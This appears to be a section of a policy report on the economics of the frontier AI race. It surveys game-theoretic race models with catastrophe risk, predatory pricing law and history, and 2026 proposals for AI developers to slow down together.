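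Anthropic's behaviour in the spring of 2026 suggests that a stand-alone developer may also make its customers wait. Stratechery reported that the company was short of computing power for its existing models and that users were complaining that Claude had got worse. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a more advanced model, Mythos, which it offered to only a small group of organisations. It said it limited access because of the danger of cyberattacks, though Stratechery thought the shortage was another reason. Anthropic could risk disappointing customers because demand was growing so fast. If it lost funding because AI sales had fallen, it would need every paying customer it had and would be more likely to cut back on research.

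Stand-alone developers also depend on how their cloud providers allocate chips. Microsoft puts Azure customers, including OpenAI, last when it allocates its own. Contracts give those customers some protection, but a developer that needed more chips than it had reserved would be last in line for the extra ones. A shortage of money at Microsoft could therefore slow OpenAI's research before it slowed Microsoft's own.

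## What race models say when a racer has outside profits

How fast a developer goes also depends on its rivals, and economists have studied this for decades with models of races. Most of these models leave out profits from other businesses because those profits don't change how much a company gains by winning. A company that earns $100 billion from search, for example, keeps that money whether it wins or loses.

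Outside profits matter when the race and the other business affect each other. For example, profits from a search business can make AI research cheaper to fund, the winner of the race might take some of that business, and a catastrophe might destroy all of it. Cheaper funding should make a developer race harder, while having more to lose in a catastrophe should make it more careful. Existing models help show which effect is stronger, but most cover only part of the problem.

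### Patent races

Glenn Loury's 1979 model is one of the simplest race models. Several companies want the same patent, and each decides once how much to invest. A larger investment gives a company a better chance of succeeding in each period, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that an extra rival makes each company invest less, because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more companies are looking for it. A year later, Lee and Wilde changed the model so that companies pay for research as they go instead of upfront. In their version, each company invests more when it has more rivals. AI developers also pay for at least part of their research as they go.

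In later models, companies watch each other and respond. In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model of an uncertain race, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

Race models usually assume that a company can spend as much as it likes. Schroth and Szalay (2010, *Cash Breeds Success*) studied companies that must raise money from an investor who can't check how hard they work. In their model, a company is more likely to win if it starts with more cash and assets, and if its rivals start with less. Data on US drug patents from 1975 to 1999 fit that prediction. Alphabet's cash should therefore help it against a developer that depends on investors, but the advantage shrinks when investors are as generous as they were to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

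### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) adds the possibility of disaster, which patent race models leave out. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

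Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en).

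If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

We can add outside profits to this model by giving every team another business worth b, which survives a rival's victory but not a disaster. Losing to a rival is then less bad relative to a disaster, so e effectively falls to e/(1 + b). With two teams, another business worth as much as the AI prize would cut the risk from 50% to zero. That result is far too neat to believe as a forecast, but the direction makes sense. The benefit vanishes if a rival's victory would also destroy the other business.

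Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed and the risk rises. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If outside profits act like extra resources, they speed up the race in this model but could either raise or lower the risk.

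### When companies would stop together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and oversight, rises at a steady speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the leading company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits for good, and the risk never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold.

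A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without any risk. Suppose the companies discount future profits at rate r and the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Racing together is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) per unit of current profit, and pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is at least as good when

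λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

A company whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing, because it loses ground as well as growth. It will slow only if λ is above (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs create three regions. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5:

- below a risk of 0.5, the companies can't sustain pacing and both race
- between 0.5 and 1, both racing and both pacing are stable
- above 1, pacing is stable and a race at full speed isn't.

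In an example from the middle region, with an effective risk of 0.9, racing is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit and pacing together is worth 0.40, so both companies would prefer to pace together. But a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would get only 0.340, so it won't slow down first unless it expects the rival to follow.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, a company can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it gains. Pacing then survives in the middle region only if the delay before release is short. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. This is probably because teams in their model can't respond to what they learn once they have chosen a safety level. AI developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

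Development has no direct cost in this model, as if every company had unlimited money and no other business to lose. If risk rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, companies that care more about distant profits are more willing to pace their development, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages. Funding may matter here, since a company that funds research from search profits can probably be more patient than one whose investors paid for fast growth.

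An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), offers a simple way to include outside profits. Its two companies can stop only once and for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where

growth rate of profit from going further = risk of disaster.

Suppose a stand-alone developer earns $10 billion a year and another year of development would add $2 billion, or 20%. A diversified developer with the same AI business and $90 billion of other profits would gain only 2%. If the risk of disaster is 5% a year, two stand-alone developers would continue and two diversified ones would stop. The paper assumes identical companies, so its result doesn't cover a race between one of each kind.

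It does show how much trust matters. If each company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, both race until disaster when trust is low. When trust is moderate, they might either stop at once or race to disaster. Learning of a rival's decision faster can make matters worse at first, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. A state pauses if its rival does when C is at least 1.6, and pauses even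 if its rival races when C is at least 8.9. If one state is ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

The same formulas can describe companies if C includes the outside profits that a catastrophe would destroy. A diversified developer whose other businesses are worth twice the AI prize would then pause if its rival did, while a stand-alone developer with nothing else to lose would race.

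### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan, whose formula for arrival times assumes 18 months at full speed, chose that figure to represent three developers racing each other. Each developer's payoff is

chance of avoiding catastrophe × discount for delay × (prize × chance of winning it + other value).

The prize is commercial leadership. A developer keeps the "other value" whoever wins, but loses it in a catastrophe. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A common rule sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that is best for them jointly. The research shares below are percentages of each developer's computing power. The months in the bottom row are a new calculation, and the other figures are Gan's.

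| | Research share | Months between milestones | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three race, with the other value tripled relative to the prize | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |

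Developers race faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger its research creates for the others. Removing the competition first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if each developer first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the competition second accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the competition's share is 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average.

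So the contest clearly matters, but these percentages depend on its assumed strength, which Gan set so that three racing developers would devote half of their computing power to research. The 69 months are also hard to take literally, because a research share of 0.06% is effectively a pause and the model has no foreign developer that might overtake everyone in the meantime.

One developer achieves much less by slowing alone. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they then arrive after about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. Requiring more safety research helps, but it doesn't slow the race. When all developers must devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance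 of catastrophe is still 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

In an ideal form of open source, every developer would publish every discovery immediately. None could get ahead, because research by any of them would advance all of them equally, and so they would slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. In practice, companies release some of their work late and keep the rest secret.

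Outside profits can be counted as part of the "other value". As the bottom row of the table shows, tripling this value relative to the prize makes three racing developers take 29 months instead of 18. This large effect favours the view that diversified developers are easier to slow, but it depends on the other business surviving a rival's victory. If the winner would take over search, for example, search profits belong in the prize and make the race faster. Also, when the other value is this large, a small slowdown by one developer leads its rivals to speed up slightly.

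The model leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so developers lose nothing when they take chips away from customers. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), includes customers but replaces the rivals with a regulator. In its main example, customers give up about two months' worth of services to make room for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The developer loses nothing in this model either, because Gan counts what customers lose but not the developer's lost sales. A diversified developer could presumably bear those lost sales more easily than a stand-alone one.

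### Cheap money and more to lose

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model with room for both effects of outside profits. (This is Mckay Jensen, not the Michael Jensen who wrote about free cash flow.) Players buy computing power at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. The prize is worth 1, and a player's payoff is

chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × d − r × computing power,

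where d is what the player would lose in a disaster. A diversified developer would have a low r because its money is cheap and a high d because it has more to lose.

Whether cheap computing power makes identical players safer depends on how quickly better performance makes AI harder to control. Suppose a 1% increase in safety spending raises the odds of avoiding disaster by α%, a 1% increase in performance spending raises performance by β%, and each 1% of extra performance lowers those odds by θ%. Doubling both kinds of spending then multiplies a player's odds by 2^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes everyone less safe when θ is greater than α/β, and safer when it is smaller. If α and β are both 0.5, the turning point is θ = 1.

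If computing power becomes cheaper for only one player, a moderate subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, but a very large one makes disaster almost impossible because the other player can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes the prize has a fixed size. A developer that also wanted better AI for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance.

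An appendix examines players that differ in how much they would lose in a disaster. For many settings, it is safer to subsidise the player with less to lose. If the player with more to lose gets the subsidy, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the subsidised player's extra spending on safety may not make up for that. A developer with cheap money and a lot to lose could therefore behave responsibly and still make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of parameter values, so there may be exceptions.

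### A game with two developers

A simpler game, invented for this report, shows how cheap money and outside profits have opposing effects. Its numbers are chosen for clarity.

Two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. Their AI profits total 100, which they share equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. The rival also loses a tenth of its outside profits, which the racer doesn't gain. If either developer races, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. B is a developer's outside profits, and c is the cost it feels from racing, which is high for a company that struggles to raise money.

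| A developer's payoff | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It slows | 50 + B | 0.95(20 + 0.9B) |
| It races | 0.95(80 + B) − c | 0.95(50 + B) − c |

If its rival slows, a developer does at least as well by slowing too when

0.05(80 + B) ≥ 30 − c.

The left side is what it expects to lose in a catastrophe by racing alone. The right side is the extra 30 it would earn by getting ahead, minus the cost of racing. Here are the payoffs for three developers.

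| Developer | c | B | Both slow | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race | Best reply if its rival slows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone, wary investors | 28 | 0 | 50 | 48 | 19 | 19.5 | Slow |
| Stand-alone, eager investors | 5 | 0 | 50 | 71 | 19 | 42.5 | Race |
| Diversified | 5 | 500 | 550 | 546 | 446.5 | 517.5 | Slow |

The stand-alone developer slows when wary investors make racing expensive, but always races once eager investors make it cheap. The diversified developer can race just as cheaply, but it would be risking 500 of outside profits for an extra 30 from AI. A 5% chance of losing that 500 costs it 25 on average, which is enough to make it slow down.

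Outside profits have to be very large to make a developer slow down. With c at 5, B must be at least 420, over eight times the 50 that each developer earns from AI if both slow. If B were 200, the developer would race. The hardest company to slow may therefore be one with enough outside profit to race comfortably but not enough for the risk of losing it to outweigh the gains from racing. The required B falls to 170 if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and rises to 2,420 if the chance is 1%.

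When the diversified developer competes with a stand-alone one that has eager investors, both race, because the stand-alone developer races whatever its rival does. The diversified developer gets 517.5 and the stand-alone one gets 42.5, whereas they would get 550 and 50 if both slowed. If wary investors raised the stand-alone developer's cost from 5 to at least 26, it would be willing to slow as long as its rival did.

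### If the rival races anyway

All three developers race if they expect their rival to race. Racing is then better than slowing by

0.95(30 + 0.1B) − c,

which is 0.5 for the stand-alone developer with wary investors, 23.5 for the one with eager investors and 71 for the diversified developer. Slowing alone no longer prevents a catastrophe, because the rival has already created the 5% risk. The diversified developer now has the strongest reason to race, since it would otherwise lose a tenth of its outside profits.

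Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect". Suppose AI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe would cost each company D. If the company that deploys second gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is. Companies may therefore deploy AI that they expect to lose money on after accounting for the danger. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the company waits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the advantage of going first. The two results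 are consistent, and both appear in the invented game.

In Tan's model, a company gains less by going first if it will share in its rival's success. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic might therefore slightly weaken Alphabet's wish to win. If a company thinks it is more careful than its rival, the danger matters again, but it encourages racing: the more the company has to lose, the more eager it is to deploy before the rival does. A diversified developer that considered itself the only responsible one might race harder because of its outside profits.

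A developer usually has to guess what its rival will do. In the invented game, the stand-alone developer with wary investors should slow if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will. The diversified developer has to be almost 95% sure, because it gains only 4 if both slow and loses 71 if it slows alone. If B were 1,000, it would still have to be 80% sure. Outside profits can make a company want a joint slowdown but also make it very nervous that its rival will cheat.

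### If a catastrophe wouldn't hurt the company

The diversified developer is willing to slow only because a catastrophe would destroy its outside profits. Human extinction would do that, but not every disaster would. After a serious accident, governments might shut down advanced AI and leave search and advertising alone. In that case, B drops out of the comparison, and a developer matches a rival's slowdown only if c is at least 26. The stand-alone developer with wary investors would still slow down, but the diversified one would race. A court that made the company pay damages from its search profits would restore some of its caution.

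If a catastrophe wouldn't hurt the company at all, or its managers ignored the danger, c would have to be at least 30. All three developers would then race whatever their rival did. Outside profits would make racing cheaper, with no offsetting benefit.

This can happen even if managers see some danger. With c at 5 and B at 500, the diversified developer slows only if its managers put the chance of catastrophe at 4.3% or more. If they thought it was 4%, they would race even against a rival that had slowed down.

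## Whether subsidised prices drive rivals out

A company with profits from other businesses could sell its AI models below cost until competitors without such profits gave up. Economists call this predatory pricing if the company aims to drive out or discipline its rivals and plans to raise prices afterwards. Low prices alone aren't predatory, since companies often sell a new product at a loss while customers get to know it.

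Predation is an investment. The losses come first, and the higher profits that come later, known as recoupment, have to repay them with interest. Suppose a developer loses $5 billion a year for three years and could earn 10% on its money elsewhere. In today's money, the losses cost

5 ÷ 1.1 + 5 ÷ 1.1² + 5 ÷ 1.1³ = $12.4 billion.

If the developer's rivals leave and it earns an extra $3 billion every year from the fourth year on, the gain is worth $22.5 billion today. If new competitors enter after two years of high prices, the gain is worth only $3.9 billion. The high prices have to last about eight and a half years for the developer to break even. If the plan could fail completely, it is justified only when the chance of success is above 55%, even if success would bring a permanent gain.

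### Why predation looked irrational

In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) reviewed the record of the 1911 Standard Oil case, more than 13,500 pages, and found little or no evidence that the company had ruined small refiners by underselling them one town at a time. Standard Oil had long been the textbook example of this practice. McGee also argued that it would have been a bad strategy, because a company that pushes the price down has to serve the customers it attracts, and so sells more at a loss than its rivals do. With 75% of the market and the same costs as everyone else, it loses three times as much as all its rivals combined. The rivals can meanwhile close their plants, leave it with the loss-making business, and reopen when the price recovers.

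McGee thought buying rivals was cheaper than driving them out with a price war, because the monopoly profits begin at once. Standard Oil bought more than 220 businesses, including 123 refineries. McGee also rejected the idea that a price war costs a company nothing if it has profits elsewhere. If Alphabet loses a billion dollars of search profit in a price war, it can't spend that money on something better.

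His argument that rivals can reopen is weaker for AI than for oil. A closed refinery still works a year later, but a frontier model loses its lead within months, so a developer that stops training can't resume where it left off. Its researchers can still start again elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. McGee suspected that this ability made skilled people the hardest assets to remove from an industry.

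### When investors cut a rival off

In 1966 the economist Lester Telser examined the advantage of a long purse, the ability to bear losses for longer than a rival can. If a price war costs the predator $3 billion for every $1 billion it costs the rival, a predator with $100 billion can still outlast a rival with $10 billion. But a rival that will be profitable once the war ends should be able to raise money against those profits, and a predator that expects this has no reason to start the war.

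Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why investors might not fund a company through a period of losses. Investors worry that managers will waste their money, so they threaten to stop funding a company after bad results. The threat keeps managers honest, but it also gives competitors a reason to cause bad results.

Suppose Beacon, the invented stand-alone developer, has a 30% chance of a bad first year, after which its investors would give it nothing more. Lantern, with its advertising profits, could spend $1 billion on price cuts that raise that chance to 80%, and would gain $4 billion if Beacon closed. The cuts add 50 percentage points to the chance of closure, which is worth $2 billion to Lantern, so it makes them. If Beacon's investors had committed to refinance it half the time after a bad year, the cuts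 would be worth only the $1 billion they cost, and Lantern would gain nothing overall. But Beacon's managers would then have less to fear from running the company badly. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the best contract balances the danger of price cuts by rivals against the danger of bad management.

Patrick Bolton later turned the theory into a test that a court could use. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, list five conditions:

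- the rival depends on outside finance
- that finance depends on its early results
- the price cuts hurt those results enough to threaten its funding
- the predator knows this
- the predator has money of its own, or much better access to credit.

They found all five in a fight over cable television in Sacramento, California. A newcomer with $6 million laid cable past 5,000 homes and needed 25–30% of them as customers to break even. The existing operator slashed its prices, at a cost of about $1 million, and the newcomer signed up only 170 homes. It stopped expanding after eight months and eventually abandoned nearly $5 million of equipment. The operator's files included a memo about sending a message to the newcomer's bankers. The operator later had to pay $12 million to settle a lawsuit.

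### Frightening the next entrant

A price war that loses money in one market can still be profitable overall if it deters entry into others. Suppose a company sells in ten markets. Fighting an entrant in one of them costs $0.9 billion more than tolerating it, but each entrant deterred saves $0.6 billion. If one fight deters entry in the other nine markets, it saves $5.4 billion.

The logical problem with this is that the company has no later entrants to deter in the last market, so it would give in there, and the last entrant knows it. The company then has no reason to fight in the ninth market either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this reasoning can fail if entrants see even a small chance that the company is the kind that fights whatever the cost. A company that would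 rather not fight then has a reason to imitate one that always does.

Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, found something like this in American sugar refining. In 1887 a group of refiners with 80% of the industry's capacity combined into the Sugar Trust. Two new refineries opened in 1898, one owned by Arbuckle Brothers, the country's leading coffee roaster, and the other by Claus Doscher, who was interested only in refining sugar. The Trust cut its prices, and for long stretches of the next two years they were at or below the cost of production. Genesove and Mullin estimate that this cost the Trust $21.1 million in profit.

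In 1900 the Trust's president gained control of Doscher's refinery and two others for payments of about $424,000 a year. Without the price war, the three could have expected yearly profits of $4.5 million if prices stayed as high as in the mid-1890s, or $1.4 million if competition was tougher. The Trust therefore saved between $0.9 million and $4.1 million a year, a return of 4.4% to 19.3% on its losses in the price war. At 10% interest, the war was a bad investment at the low end of that range and a very good one at the high end. The war may also have discouraged other competitors, since independent refiners added capacity a little over half as fast after it as before. McGee had doubted that a price war could lower the cost of buying rivals enough to pay for itself, and had suggested checking the prices paid, which in sugar were mostly evidence against his view.

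The two newcomers had nearly identical plants, but Doscher sold out for $2.24 million after spending $4 million, while Arbuckle Brothers stayed in the business and made money. Its coffee profits may have helped it hold out, but it also had a patented packaging machine that earned it a better price for some of its sugar. Genesove and Mullin found no sign of creditors pressing the refiners who sold, so they put more weight on the Trust's reputation than on its financial resources.

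The Trust also stopped its price war in the summer of 1899, when people were canning fruit and demand for sugar was highest. It was willing to lose up to about $4 for every $1 it cost the newcomers.

### What courts ask for

In 1975 the legal scholars Areeda and Turner proposed that American courts treat a price as predatory only if it is below average variable cost, which is the cost per unit sold, leaving out fixed costs such as the factory. The rule made lawsuits much harder to win. According to Bolton and colleagues, plaintiffs' success rate in reported cases fell from 77% to 8% in the seven years after the proposal.

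The U.S. Supreme Court added a recoupment requirement in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). It held that a plaintiff must prove both that the prices were below an appropriate measure of cost and that the predator had a realistic prospect of earning its losses back. The cigarette maker Liggett had introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson undercut it, selling below average variable cost for 18 months. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled before setting aside the verdict. The Supreme Court upheld the trial court's decision against Liggett.

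Brown & Williamson had only about 11–12% of the market. It bore its losses alone but would have shared the benefit of higher prices later with other companies, so the industry would have had to collect about $9 in excess profits for Brown & Williamson to recover each $1 it had lost. The same arithmetic applies to AI as long as several developers survive. If the predator in the earlier calculation had a quarter of the market, customers would have to pay all developers an extra $12 billion a year for it to collect its extra $3 billion.

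McGee's paper contributed a lot to this scepticism. *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (Dalton and Esposito, 2007) describes it as an apparent foundation of the Supreme Court's position. Economists have since moved away from that scepticism. Bolton and colleagues cite a study that found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 litigated cases, although this is weak evidence of how common it is among companies that never go to court. But plaintiffs won none of the 37 reported cases in the six years after the *Brooke* decision, though three were settled.

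A rule based on variable cost also fits AI poorly. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion developing a model, which then costs $3 to run for every million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If the model processes 2,000 trillion tokens before the developer retires it, development adds another $3 per million. A price of $4 covers the running cost, so it passes Areeda and Turner's test, but the developer would not recover all of its development spending. Bolton and colleagues would compare the price with the full cost of $6. A dominant developer charging $4 would then have to offer a legitimate reason, such as introducing customers to a new product, and the plaintiff would have to show that the price was predatory despite that reason.

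European law is easier on plaintiffs, but it applies only to companies that already dominate a market, and no developer clearly dominates frontier AI yet. In 1991, in a case against the chemicals company AKZO, the EU's Court of Justice treated prices below average variable cost as abusive. It also condemned prices that cover average variable cost but not average total cost if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In a 2009 case about France Télécom's broadband prices, the court ruled that regulators don't have to prove that the company could recoup its losses. The $4 price could therefore be legal in the United States but illegal in Europe, if the developer were dominant and documents showed that the price was meant to eliminate a competitor.

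China's Price Law of 1997 forbids any business, whether or not it dominates its market, to sell below cost in order to push out competitors, with exceptions for things like fresh food and surplus stock. A price cut by Alibaba or ByteDance could therefore break the law, but cost and intention are no easier to prove in China than anywhere else.

### Could richer rivals squeeze Anthropic?

MBI Deep Dives argues that they could. Dario Amodei had illustrated the economics of AI with a gross margin of 67%, so $67 of every $100 in revenue is left after the cost of running the models. In the newsletter's scenario, richer competitors force that margin down to 30%. Running costs would still be $33, so the price of the same service would fall from $100 to about $47, and gross profit would fall from $67 to $14. Anthropic would then have to sell nearly five times as much to pay for the same amount of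 training.

A price war like that could slow a stand-alone developer without bankrupting it, because the developer funds its next model partly from the margin on its current one. It would also probably be legal in the United States. A competitor with Anthropic's running costs could charge $47 and still cover them. Alphabet, which designs its own chips, may have lower costs and could charge even less without any subsidy from search.

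The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't look like a price war of this kind. OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below the 46% it had expected, according to figures from The Information quoted by MBI Deep Dives. But OpenAI blamed unexpectedly high demand, which forced it to buy expensive computing power at the last minute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% and was still growing quickly. Google Cloud's operating margin was about 36% and that of AWS was almost 39%. Both could still be selling some AI products below cost, but doing so on a scale that could cripple Anthropic would be hard to hide in those margins.

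The main reason is probably a shortage of computing power. The Sugar Trust had enough capacity to supply the whole country east of the Rockies by itself, so it could take any customer who left a rival. The cloud companies had no such spare capacity in 2026. A hyperscaler that halved its prices would mostly have lengthened its own queue, while giving up revenue from customers who would have paid in full. AI companies were in something like the position of sugar refiners in summer, when a price war cost the most. The Supreme Court names a lack of spare capacity as a reason to dismiss a predation case without a trial.

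That could change quickly if demand fell. Hyperscalers would have idle chips that cost little to run, and prices might drop towards the running cost even if no one intended to ruin a competitor. A price war would then be cheapest to fight just when investors were most nervous and a stand-alone developer's funding was most fragile.

Even then, Anthropic would be hard to starve of funds, because its cash could last for years even if its revenue halved. Bolton's conditions are a much better fit for a smaller developer that has to persuade investors to fund each new model.

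### Raising prices afterwards

A predator would also need the higher prices to last, which is difficult when anyone with enough chips can run free, open models. The best of these are only months behind the frontier. If an open model costs $2 per million tokens to run and customers would pay $3 more for something better, a monopolist can't charge much above $5, even after its rivals have failed. A developer also can't recoup its losses by publishing a model, waiting for competitors to fail and then charging for it, because other people already have copies.

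Chinese developers also put pressure on prices. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) notes that DeepSeek and others have released products that rival American models and compete with them on price. But open models still need chips, and the hyperscalers own a great many, so they might recoup their losses by charging more for computing power instead of models.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* describes how AI companies could recoup their losses from low prices even when customers have better or cheaper alternatives. In its account, the companies sell AI cheaply for about three years while businesses build it into their work. By the time prices rise, switching is too expensive because those businesses have instructions and tests written for one model, security approvals for one supplier, and contracts that last for years.

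Customers don't seem to be locked in yet. A few months of weaker models hurt Anthropic's growth in 2026, which probably wouldn't have happened if businesses couldn't switch. Amazon's Bedrock service makes switching easier. But software agents that run a company's daily operations may be harder to replace than a chatbot, so lock-in could grow.

### Ruining your own customer

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in stand-alone developers and rent them computing power, which gives them another reason not to drive those developers out of business. In the recoupment calculation, a successful predator gained $22.5 billion and spent $12.4 billion, for a net gain of $10.1 billion. If it owned just 0.7% of a victim worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, the loss on its shares would cancel that gain, and it would also lose the rental income.

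But the gain could be much larger than in that example. A hyperscaler that could capture a third of Anthropic's value by driving it out would gain $500 billion, so the loss of a 10% stake worth $150 billion wouldn't deter it. Owning shares in one rival also doesn't protect the others. In 1891 the Sugar Trust's president secretly bought 45% of a competitor's Philadelphia refinery. The Trust then resumed the price war, and three other refiners, who thought the two companies were still enemies, sold out cheaply. Genesove and Mullin put the Trust's return on the whole episode at 19.5%.

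The hyperscalers' stakes are public, so nobody is being fooled in that way. But *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* treats Microsoft and OpenAI as one coalition, and Amazon and Anthropic as another, each using cheap capacity to win customers from everyone else. On that view, developers without a hyperscaler behind them are most at risk.

A price war also seems a clumsy way to drive out a rival, because a supplier can hurt one without selling anything below cost. Suppose Google rents out computing power for $3 per million tokens, and both Google and a developer renting from it sell their models for $6. If Google raises the rent to $4 and cuts its model's price to $5, the developer's margin falls from $3 to $1 if it matches the cut, while Google may still make a profit on both. The US Supreme Court refused in 2009 to treat such a squeeze as an offence in itself, but the EU's Court of Justice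 has condemned it in telecoms. Anthropic has some protection because it rents from several companies, while a developer with one supplier has very little. Corrigan also worries about incumbents' control of data, models and the channels through which people get AI products.

### Fewer developers

If low prices or expensive chips drove some developers out, the survivors might go more slowly, as several models of the race predict. An agreement to slow development would have fewer parties to satisfy and fewer data centres to inspect. But the survivors would probably be the companies with the most money and any developers they chose to support. A government that wanted to restrain them would have fewer other suppliers, and would find it harder to punish a company whose models its own departments relied on.

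AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was rich enough to fund the research at Bell Labs that led to the semiconductor and the solar cell. Corrigan reports that it also kept the answering machine and the speakerphone off the market for fear they would damage its telephone business. So a company without serious competitors can hold a technology back. But AT&T did so to protect its profits, not the public, and its researchers kept working. A dominant AI developer might likewise release new models slowly while continuing to build stronger ones for its own use.

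## Who would agree to slow down, and what competition law allows

Leaders of several AI companies said in 2026 that developers should slow down together. The accord they signed at the White House in September doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and a private agreement that did might be illegal.

### From a call for a pause to an accord without one

| 2026 | Proposal | What it asks for | Does it limit speed? |
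| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic Institute's call | A way for developers and governments to slow or pause together | Not yet |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* petition | US government support for the tools that pacing would need | Not yet |
| 12 September | Amodei's three-step plan | Outside evaluators in every company, then limits on the pace of progress, then a global agreement | Only in the later steps |
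| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

The June proposal came from Anthropic's research arm. Anthropic ruled out pausing alone, Quartz reported, because that would change who led the field and little else. It wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. The parties would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

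Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July petition. The people who signed it didn't necessarily want progress to be slower than it is now. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, as saying that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

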